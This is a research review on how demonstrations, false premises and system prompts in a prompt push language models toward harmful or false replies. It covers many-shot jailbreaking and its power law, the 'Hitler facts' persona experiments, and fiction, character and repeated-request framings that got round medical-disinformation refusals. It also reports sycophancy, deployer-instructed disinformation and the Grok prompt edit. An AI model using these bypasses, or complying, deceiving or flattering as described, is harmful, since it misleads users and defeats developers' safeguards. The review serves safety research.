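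Such a model wouldn't refute the theorem, because it violates the theorem's assumption of distinguishability. To violate it for every prompt, the model would have to discount everything that P₋ predicts better than P₊, including text that doesn't look hostile. If even one kind of text kept adding evidence, the original argument would apply to prompts of that kind. Broad discounting would also interfere with legitimate uses, such as when a novelist supplies a villain's earlier dialogue so that the model can infer how the villain speaks.

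## Examples that steer a model toward harmful behaviour

Wolf and colleagues' theorem assumes that ill-behaved text in a prompt is evidence for more bad behaviour, but it does not specify what a model infers from such text. Suppose a prompt shows an assistant answering a harmful request. The model might infer that this assistant answers every request, that it answers harmful ones in particular, that it has a bad character, or that the user wants it to continue a pattern. These inferences lead to different predictions about how the model will behave when researchers mix harmful examples with harmless ones or present the same harmful text in another way.

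In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that assistants trained to refuse harmful requests comply with them more often as the prompt includes more demonstrations of an assistant complying, and that the increase is predictable. Most work of this kind has used only harmful demonstrations, so it can't show which of the four inferences the models made.

### Which demonstrations count

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed two kinds of demonstration. The assistant gives a helpful answer in both, but the request is harmful in one kind and harmless in the other. They compared three hypotheses:

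- Total count: the model learns that the assistant complies, so only the total number of demonstrations matters.
- Harmful count: only the harmful demonstrations matter, because the model already answers harmless requests by default.
- Joint count: both kinds matter, but not equally. Harmless demonstrations could make harmful compliance more likely (amplification) or less likely (dilution).

One study tested four open-weight assistants on 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request was tried twice, with different random demonstrations inserted as earlier turns of the conversation. A classifier identified refusals, and every other reply counted as compliance. The compliance rates therefore measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much harm their replies could do.

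The first test kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied the share that were harmful. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, whereas under the total-count hypothesis it should have stayed level. The same happened when the harmless requests touched on sensitive subjects, and when they were rewrites of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure. So these models seem to respond to whether a request is harmful, not just to its topic or wording.

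No mixture had much effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Its compliance varied by a small but statistically significant amount at four of the six totals, and with the rewritten requests the variation was not significant at any total. The total-count hypothesis is hard to test on a model that the demonstrations barely affect.

The second test kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed and varied the number of harmless ones. Dai and Patel fitted this formula to the results:

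log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, β₂ is zero. A positive β₂ means amplification, and a negative one means dilution. The last column of the table shows how much 31 harmless demonstrations would change the odds of compliance compared with none, calculated from the formula.

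| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

For example, if harmful demonstrations had brought Gemma to 50% compliance, 31 harmless ones would lower that to about 33%. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is so slight that it may not be real. Its p-value is 0.011, but the regression pools about 42,000 replies to the same 1,404 requests. Replies to one request tend to resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the significance.

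### What the harmless demonstrations are evidence of

The simplest Bayesian account predicts the observed dependence on the number of harmful demonstrations. Suppose the model assigns probabilities to two kinds of assistant, one that answers nearly all requests and one that refuses nearly all harmful ones. Both would answer a question about baking bread in much the same way, so a harmless demonstration favours neither. If the first answers a harmful request 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time, each harmful demonstration multiplies the odds of the first by 19. Five harmful demonstrations would overcome prior odds of a million to one against it.

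OLMo's results fit the prediction about harmless demonstrations, but harmful demonstrations changed the models' behaviour far less than the corresponding prediction implies. With 48 harmful demonstrations and 16 harmless ones, Llama complied only 17 percentage points more often than with no demonstrations. Models may give less weight to repetitive or pasted-in evidence.

The Bayesian account can explain dilution only if the requests also count as evidence. Suppose nearly all requests in ordinary conversations are harmless, but only half are in conversations with an assistant that answers everything. Each harmless exchange then roughly halves the odds that the assistant is of this second kind. Dai and Patel similarly suggest that harmless demonstrations reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. But the account would predict amplification if the alternative were an assistant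 that is unusually eager to please, because a series of eager answers is evidence for that assistant. Because the Bayesian account can fit all three results, none of them strongly supports it. Predicting in advance which models would show dilution would be a much better test.

The harmless demonstrations probably made Llama more likely to refuse. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, its compliance was 10.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. If dilution happened only because additional text drew attention away from the harmful demonstrations, compliance would not have fallen below the rate with no demonstrations.

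### The effect of preference training

Dai and Patel repeated the second test on versions of OLMo from successive stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless demonstrations increased harmful compliance. The coefficient β₂ was 0.092, so 31 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of compliance by about 38%. After preference training, β₂ was −0.011, which is not significantly different from zero. Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged, at −0.012.

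Supervised training may have taught the model a general habit of cooperating, which preference training then separated from its response to harmful requests. If so, preference training did more than make harmful compliance rarer. A lower prior would reduce β₀ in the formula and leave β₂ unchanged, but the same harmless demonstrations stopped having an effect. This resembles what Arora and colleagues found in small networks. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, and Dai and Patel don't claim to know whether the network represents cooperation and harmful compliance separately.

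They suspect that GPT-OSS-20B resists because its developers trained it against long series of harmful demonstrations.

### Order and format

Changing the order of the demonstrations, with 32 of each kind, also changed compliance by 35 points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo, but hardly at all in GPT-OSS-20B. In the first three models, the demonstrations nearest the question had more influence, as Kossen and colleagues had found with changing labels. This can't explain the dilution in the second test, because the harmless demonstrations always came before the harmful ones.

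The models also differed in whether they copied the format of the demonstrations when they refused a request. When every demonstrated answer began with the same neutral word, Llama used that word in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never used it when refusing. The demonstrations therefore seem to affect the format of Llama's replies separately from which requests it answers. A single measure of how strongly demonstrations influence a model would miss this, because they can change the format of its replies without changing which requests it answers.

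### From bad conduct to a bad character

Bad examples can also affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and the first case was models that expressed malice after training on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the same code caused far less broad misalignment when the training data presented it as material for a security course. Marks and colleagues explain this kind of result by noting that writing flawed code on request suggests obedience rather than malice.

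*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that the effect depends on a small set of directions in the activations that exist before the harmful training. When the researchers removed these directions throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added them to a model without the harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. This is good evidence that such training draws on a character the model could already represent. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as unsettled. Some researchers emphasise a persona, others the intent implied by the data, and others the training process, and their studies differ too much to test these explanations against each other.

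Prompts can have a similar effect without training. Afonin and colleagues found that a few examples of narrow misconduct in a prompt can make some models misbehave on unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that examples in a prompt and training shift the same internal directions for traits such as "evil". If so, prompting and training may work partly through the same mechanism.

The strongest evidence that models infer a persona from a prompt comes from examples that contain no bad conduct. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, written as answers to questions and without his name (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026). As the number of facts grew, Llama 3.3 70B increasingly identified itself as Hitler, along an S-shaped curve that was steepest at about six facts. The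 formula that Bigelow and colleagues had used for dark personality traits fitted this curve well. Across 38 other questions, the model's average alignment score, as judged by another model, fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. The examples contained no harmful answers to copy, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about Hitler.

The researchers also tested evidence against a persona, which the experiments on dark traits lacked. They trained GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts, then gave it prompts in which an assistant answered personal questions as an ordinary AI would. These prompts restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data but only 14% after five, as one would expect if training sets a prior that a prompt has to overcome. But after one or two passes, the first few ordinary answers made the Hitler persona more likely, perhaps because their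 question-and-answer layout resembled the training data and so acted as evidence for the persona, at first outweighing the answers' content.

Other results fit less well. For instance, putting up to 90 of the archaic bird names in a prompt produced essentially none of the shift to the 19th century that training on them had caused. Berczi and colleagues suggest that bird names don't point to a coherent persona. That explanation seems unsatisfactory to me, because the names apparently pointed to one clearly enough when the model was trained on them.

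A reader who tried a version of the experiment found that Llama commented on the exercise, for instance that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing, and that personas induced by a prompt are largely role-play. If so, the model may have inferred who the facts describe and that the user wants an impersonation, neither of which requires it to change its estimate of what the Assistant is like.

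### The same advice as conduct and as documents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how much the effect of harmful text on a model depends on its presentation. They used sets of eight pieces of harmful advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented the advice as answers to earlier questions and ended with a new question for the model to answer. The other left out the earlier questions and presented the same answers, word for word, as documents to consult.

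For each topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 64 test questions with each of ten sets of advice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count.

With the advice as demonstrations, 30.6% of replies were misaligned for finance and 32.3% for sports. With documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. The rate was higher with demonstrations for all ten sets in both topics. Asked in a test question about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model with the demonstrations recommended cutting off friends and family at home. With the documents, it suggested learning some of the language and meeting people.

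Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical danger, so a model could have given bad answers to them without generalising far. On the 35 questions about neither, the rates for finance were 28.6% with demonstrations and 1.1% with documents, and the rates for sports were 31.4% with demonstrations and 1.4% with documents.

The researchers also checked the automatic scores against human judgments. Two people labelled 320 replies without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their few disagreements. For finance, they judged 31.3% of the sampled replies to prompts with demonstrations to be misaligned, and none of the replies to prompts with documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%. The automatic judge missed about 15% of the replies that people called misaligned, so an oversensitive judge does not explain the gap.

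These results count against the simplest version of evidence-weighing, in which harmful text makes more harmful text likely wherever it appears. A person who consults reckless advice isn't necessarily reckless. A more careful Bayesian model would treat the documents as evidence about their authors and the demonstrations as evidence about the speaker of the next reply, so it would predict the gap between their effects.

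### Conduct to continue

A demonstration differs from a document in its layout, its apparent author and what the user seems to want. Liu and colleagues varied these separately and found that question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself. At most 0.8% of replies were misaligned when the prompt kept this layout but labelled the exchanges as bad examples or as cases involving other people. The rate was 68% when the prompt presented the advice as documents but also asked the model to follow their pattern.

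The researchers also wrote safe advice of almost the same length and gave the model the same request to follow it. The model gave misaligned replies to the 35 unrelated questions 54.3% of the time after harmful advice, for both topics, and never after safe advice. Harmful content and an invitation to continue it were both necessary. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary instruction-following would also produce this result, since a model that agrees to imitate reckless advice will give reckless advice.

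The main gap is more informative because it involved no explicit request, but a series of answered questions that ends with an unanswered one may be an implicit request. Another experiment suggests that it is. The researchers put the harmful answers in real earlier turns of a conversation, where they looked like Gemini's own replies. Without a request to continue the pattern, only 4.8% of replies were misaligned for finance and 1.0% for sports. When a prompt listed harmful answers as demonstrations, the same 35 test questions produced misaligned replies 53% to 68% of the time.

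This result fits poorly with the idea that the model updates its picture of the Assistant, and with the view that a trained model treats the Assistant's turns as its own actions and builds on them. Real earlier turns should be better evidence about the Assistant's character than a list typed by a user, yet they had much less effect. Gemini may have detected that it would not have written those turns, as Llama often did when someone else had written the start of its reply. Or it may have treated the list as a pattern to complete. Both explanations fit the replies better than a lasting change of character does, but there is no direct evidence for either from Gemini's activations.

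Liu and colleagues presented the harmful answers either as earlier assistant turns or as the output of a software tool. When the final message explicitly asked the model to follow the pattern, the source affected the share of misaligned replies for some models, as the table shows.

| Model and topic | Earlier assistant turns | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
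| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Grok, from xAI, followed the pattern mainly when it appeared to be the Assistant's own conduct, while Gemini followed it from either source. Grok's behaviour is closer to what we would expect if a model uses the conversation to work out what the Assistant is like. But the difference between the two sources for Grok was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because the comparison used only three sets of advice.

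The automatic misalignment scores for these later experiments are probably too low. One person checked 80 replies, chosen to include hard cases. They confirmed all 14 that the automatic judge had labelled misaligned and found 20 more, all from prompts that asked the model to continue harmful conduct. All 11 sampled Gemini replies to such prompts were misaligned, but the judge had flagged only two. None of the five sampled Grok replies to tool output was misaligned, so the difference between the models remains.

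### When more examples have less effect

In one experiment with Gemini, about 40% of replies were misaligned after a few demonstrations of harmful financial advice, but 7.8% were after 64, as the model refused more often. This conflicts with the idea that each harmful demonstration adds evidence for a harmful character, since more demonstrations should then never make that character less likely. However, the experiment used a single series of examples, so the later ones may have been less effective.

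A long run of terrible advice might also be evidence of something like a test or an attempt at manipulation. A Bayesian model could include that explanation as a further concept. If it started out much less likely than a reckless adviser but predicted long, uniform runs of bad advice better, it would have little influence after a few examples and dominate after many, so misaligned replies would rise and then fall. No one has yet tested whether this happened in Gemini.

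### Models with no gap

The gap between demonstrations and documents was smaller or absent in many other models. Grok showed a smaller gap for finance, 10.9% against zero. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either condition. Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 demonstrations, because they mostly refused or became incoherent.

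The zeros for GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen3.5 come from a small screening test with 32 replies per condition. The test could have missed a weak effect, because a model that misbehaves 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never misbehaving in 32 independent replies. Resistance in one setting may also not carry over to another. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found that several leading models, including GPT-5.5, ignored a record of harmful earlier actions under a neutral prompt. When instructed to be consistent with that record, they mostly continued the harmful course. The same instruction after harmless actions rarely led to harm.

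These differences between the models make it hard to attribute the effect to text prediction alone. All of the models learned from large amounts of text in which people who give reckless advice on one subject also give it on others, so if that were enough, they should all show some gap. Post-training presumably determines whether a model treats a series of bad answers as a role to adopt, a request to refuse or irrelevant material, but the developers' training methods differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

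Liu and colleagues also looked for the effect inside GPT-OSS-20B. They found a direction in its activations that was strongest when the prompt combined harmful advice with a request to continue it. But adding the direction didn't make the model misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misaligned replies no more clearly than subtracting unrelated directions. The direction may therefore reflect what the prompt contains without controlling the reply. The causal evidence for the persona explanation is therefore better for training than for prompts.

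### Marking the text as untrusted

In a final experiment, Gemini received user messages that contained the harmful advice and pressed the model to continue the pattern. One of the two versions of the message falsely claimed special authority. In half the runs, a system message labelled the material as untrusted evidence. The user messages were the same with and without this label.

Without the system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of replies were misaligned, depending on the topic and version. With it, none of the 105 replies for each of the four combinations of topic and version were misaligned. In the human check, 14 of 16 sampled replies without the message were misaligned, compared with none of 12 with it. The model could still use the marked material. In a separate task, it correctly retrieved a code from inside a marked block in all 64 attempts under each system message.

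On the evidence-weighing view, the system message stops the harmful text from being evidence of how the Assistant should behave. But developers also train models to follow system messages over users' messages, so Gemini may have just obeyed the higher-priority instruction. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because it changed the status of the text and the priority of the instructions together. Further tests could put the same warning in the user's message, or use a system message that says where the text came from without saying how to treat it. Liu and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to get around the system message.

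The protection also depends on the model keeping track of who wrote each passage. That may be fragile, because *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models rely more on a passage's style than on the markers identifying its writer when the two conflict.

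## Prompts that steer a model toward false content

Much of the harmful advice in those experiments was also false, but a model can write falsehoods without taking on a bad character. It may do so when a polite question contains a mistake. False content can also come from examples with wrong answers, system prompt instructions, or a demand for more facts than the model can supply accurately.

### Likely text and true text

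In a base model, whether a statement is true affects its probability only to the extent that people write true things in that context.

Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, a common painkiller. If asked "Is acetaminophen safer than Tylenol?", a model trained on text about both will probably reply that they are the same drug. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol", which takes the false claim for granted. Reasons usually follow a request for reasons, so the model is likely to list some, even though it has the same information about the two names in both cases.

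Bayes' rule shows how large the change could be. Suppose that after the neutral question, 5% of replies falsely say the drugs are different and 95% say they are the same. If the "tell me why" wording is 50 times as common before an explanation as before a correction, the odds of the false reply rise from 5:95 to 250:95, or from a probability of 5% to 72%.

Once a model begins a reply with "Acetaminophen is safer because", the next words almost have to be a reason. A more detailed false premise in a prompt tends to produce a more detailed falsehood. For instance, a reply that accepts a claim about older patients will probably mention age. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, models often add causes and scientific-sounding language to a false health claim instead of just restating it, which makes the claim more plausible and easier to remember.

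Better prediction doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more truthful. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguish two reasons for false answers. GPT-3 said that 1241 times 123 is 14,812 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. But it also claimed that coughing can help stop a heart attack, a mistake that people make in writing. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training text. As a model gets better at predicting that text, it should make fewer errors like the multiplication one and more imitative falsehoods.

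"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" introduced 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, and found that the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

In results added to the paper later, newer models broke this pattern. Among the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, truthfulness on a multiple-choice version of the test rose with size. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt that encouraged honest and helpful answers. Without that training, its larger models were less truthful than its smaller ones. This suggests that the larger models had the knowledge to answer more truthfully but were predicting the wrong kind of text.

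### Demonstrations of false answers

Lin and colleagues also asked the largest GPT-3 the same questions after different prompts. The default prompt had six ordinary questions with sensible answers. The "harmful" prompt had three questions answered in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and the "helpful" prompt described a professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment unless certain. Human judges scored the model's answers.

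| Prompt | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Default | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Opening of a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 21.4% |

The harmful prompt came from McGuffie and Newhouse's 2020 study of GPT-3 and radicalisation. Other early work on machine-written disinformation includes Zellers and colleagues (2019) and Kreps and colleagues (2020). The harmful prompt's three demonstrations cut the share of true answers by more than a third. When asked which conditions the sweetener aspartame causes, GPT-3 listed cancer, autism and several others after the harmful prompt, but after the helpful one it answered that aspartame was not known to cause any. None of the demonstrations mentioned aspartame. The model seems to have inferred what kind of person was answering, as the latent-concept view predicts.

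Nearly all of the helpful prompt's improvement over the default, to 58.1%, came from true but uninformative answers, which rose from 2.2% to 36.7%. Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as a true answer, and the helpful prompt encouraged that reply. By the stricter measure in the last column, GPT-3 did slightly better with no prompt. So a prompt could easily make GPT-3 say more false things or give less information, but getting more correct information out of it was much harder.

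The comparison is slightly unfair to the default prompt, because the researchers discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with it. But the ranking also holds for the 380 questions they did not filter this way, where the average truth scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.157 for the harmful prompt, 0.284 for the default and 0.595 for the helpful one.

### Where a network copies wrong answers

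In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the parts of a network that copy false demonstrations. They gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations with consistently wrong labels. They then used the logit lens, which applies the network's last step to the activations at earlier layers, to see which answer each model would have given if it had stopped there.

In the early layers, the answers were about equally accurate whether the labels were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

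Across 14 datasets, GPT-J's accuracy was 37.4% when the examples in the prompt had wrong labels. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised it to 47.7%, and switching off only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6%. When the labels were correct, the same changes lowered accuracy by less than two points. The late attention heads therefore caused most of the loss in accuracy from wrong labels in GPT-J. The effect was much weaker in the larger GPT-NeoX, where removing the late layers added only 0.9 points, less than the standard error.

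Some of these heads work like induction heads, but attend to earlier inputs of the same category and copy the labels that followed. Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads. The researchers identified five of these heads in GPT-J using a toy dataset and set their output to zero. On the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels, whereas removing five random heads made little difference.

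The researchers conjecture that the model represents the right answer internally but imitates the wrong one. However, someone who consistently swaps two labels may want the model to follow the new rule, in which case copying it is correct. The early layers still seem to rely on the labels' normal meanings. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, stopping early gave answers no better than chance.

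*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found two more groups of attention heads that help models handle false demonstrations. It studied addition problems whose answers are all one too high. The models first worked out the ordinary sum, then added one, as the demonstrations implied. If the same heads help a model follow unusual rules that a user wants, removing them to make the model more truthful would also make it worse at following those rules.

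These experiments are best read as evidence about older models. The largest model Halawi and colleagues tested had 20 billion parameters, most of the models had no instruction tuning, and all of them chose labels rather than writing factual claims.

### False premises and pressure to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found it in five commercial assistants across four tasks and thought it probably came from how developers train such models. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes an extreme case in which a user's statement that 1 + 1 = 956446 drastically reduced models' performance on simple arithmetic.

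A false statement in a prompt could lead a model to repeat the falsehood because it makes the model more likely to continue as a mistaken writer would, or because people rated agreeable answers highly during training. To separate these explanations, researchers could attribute the same statement to someone the user disagrees with. The falsehood would still be in the prompt, but repeating it would no longer please the user.

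Chen and colleagues tested whether models would write text based on false premises that they had the knowledge to reject. They chose 50 drugs with one generic and one brand name each, which the models could match almost perfectly, and asked for text that treated the two names as different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied all 50 times, and Llama-3-8B complied 47 times. The most resistant model, Llama-3-70B, refused 21 times.

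When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 of 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. When the prompt also told them to recall facts about the drugs first, both refused 47 times and correctly explained that the names referred to the same drug. Both models had complied with every request before these prompt changes. Their weights hadn't changed, so a lack of knowledge can't explain that compliance.

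The hints may also have made the models more likely to refuse any request, because telling a model it may refuse suggests that something is wrong with the request. With both hints, Llama-3-8B refused without giving the right reason in 33 of 50 cases. A useful control would add the same hints to valid requests. Chen and colleagues tested valid requests only on two models that they had trained further to reject false premises, and these complied with 15 and 12 of 20.

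All five models are several generations old and answered without reasoning first, so the 100% figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for current assistants.

A made-up term is harder for a model to reject than a mismatched drug name. Patient Safety Learning's *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025) summarises a study in which researchers wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. The chatbots were highly prone to repeating and elaborating on the invented detail. One of the researchers, quoted in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, said that one misleading phrase could lead to a confident but entirely wrong answer. A model can use a fact it has learned to reject "acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol", but to reject an invented disease it has to detect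 that it has learned nothing about the disease, while the rest of the case reads like an ordinary medical record.

### Instructions from whoever deploys the model

Users who include a false premise in a prompt usually do so by mistake, but a company or person who deploys a chatbot can deliberately use the system prompt to make it give false answers. The chatbot's users normally can't see the system prompt and may have no reason to suspect the deception.

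Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether developers' safeguards stop prompts from steering models toward false health information. They gave five models system-level instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times. With only 20 answers, Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

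Models give priority to system messages. This may have helped protect Gemini from text marked as untrusted, but it also helps a malicious deployer unless the model checks whether an instruction is acceptable.

In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa after a change to its system prompt. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

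If xAI's account is correct, editing the prompt was enough to change Grok's replies to many users at once, without retraining. However, outsiders can't check this by asking the same questions with and without the change, because xAI didn't disclose the exact wording of the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Gonzales, writing for eWeek, lists the measures xAI announced: publishing Grok's system prompts, reviewing changes more strictly and monitoring the bot around the clock.

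People noticed the problem quickly because Grok's replies had nothing to do with their questions. The chatbots in the health study would be harder to catch, since they answered the user's question and sounded like experts.

### Requests to newer models

Some newer models are much better at refusing requests for health disinformation. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues submitted 90 prompts to each of six public chatbots (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). The prompts covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism. A third of the prompts asked for the content directly, a third used a character and a third used a fictional setting. The table shows how many of each chatbot's 30 replies to each kind of prompt presented a false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

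| Chatbot (model) | Direct | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini refused every direct request but complied with 58 of the 60 indirect ones. False claims are common in stories, so a fictional setting makes a model more likely to produce them. It also makes the prompt look less like the requests the model has learned to refuse. The effect isn't uniform, since Grok complied less often with the character prompts than with direct requests.

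The software around a model may also matter. Copilot and ChatGPT used closely related models, yet Copilot produced disinformation 60 times out of 90 and ChatGPT never did. Copilot had also become worse since a similar test in 2023, when it refused every direct request, while ChatGPT and Google's chatbot had improved on such requests.

Repeated requests can also overcome a model's refusals. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, researchers asked models for medical disinformation over four consecutive rounds. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all of it. The most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o with reasoning accessed through Copilot, refused in only 15 of 50 cases.

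The zeros for ChatGPT and Claude don't show that the problem with system prompts has gone away. In the 2025 study, researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and used the models through the developers' APIs, while in the 2026 study they typed requests into public chatbots, which may have additional filters. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might refuse a user's request for false content but still follow a deployer's instructions to produce it.

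### Asking for more facts

Even a prompt that asks for good evidence can lead a model to make more false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The model tried to persuade them of a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation.

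Prompting the model to present many facts and much evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points compared with a control group, 27% more than the 8.34 points from a basic instruction to be persuasive. Strategies from persuasion research, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than the basic instruction.

The researchers then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when models were prompted to give facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the prompt for facts, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

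The number of false claims rose by a larger factor than these percentages did, because the models also made more claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the fact-heavy prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. At 25 and 10 claims, about 9.5 would be false with the fact-heavy prompt, compared with 2.2 with the others. The listener would also hear about twice as many true claims, which makes the whole argument harder to dismiss.

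The falsehoods themselves may not persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-heavy prompt. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion across all the conditions once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims.

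One possible reason is that a model can produce only so many true facts supporting a given side of an issue. After it has used the best-known ones, the prompt still makes it likely to cite another statistic or study, and an invented one can fit the conversation as well as a real one. If so, accuracy should fall as a conversation goes on, especially for positions with the least evidence. Researchers could test both predictions on the claims that Hackenburg and colleagues have already rated.

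## Defences, and which part of the process each one changes

Developers can intervene at several points between a user's prompt and the reply the user sees. In the latent-concept account, the probability of a reply is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

Training can lower the prior of an ill-behaved concept or weaken demonstrations as evidence for it. A warning in the prompt adds evidence against that concept. Filtering the training data changes p(y | c), because the model can't draw on facts it never learned, whichever concept it infers. A separate classifier doesn't change the formula, but blocks some replies before they reach the user. Real models follow the formula only roughly, but it helps to explain why these defences fail in different ways.

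### Training: the intercept and the slope

Much of the research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used prompts with up to hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They found that the effect follows a power law:

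L = C × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of demonstrations and L is the model's surprise at a harmful reply, so a lower L means that such a reply is more likely. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log L = log C − α log n

The intercept, log C, reflects how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start. The slope, α, measures how quickly demonstrations make it more likely. Suppose a model begins to comply once L falls to 0.5. Reaching that point takes (C / 0.5)^(1/α) demonstrations, which gives the following for invented values.

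| Effect of training | C | α | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Higher intercept | 8 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Flatter slope | 4 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| No slope | 4 | 0 | No number is enough |

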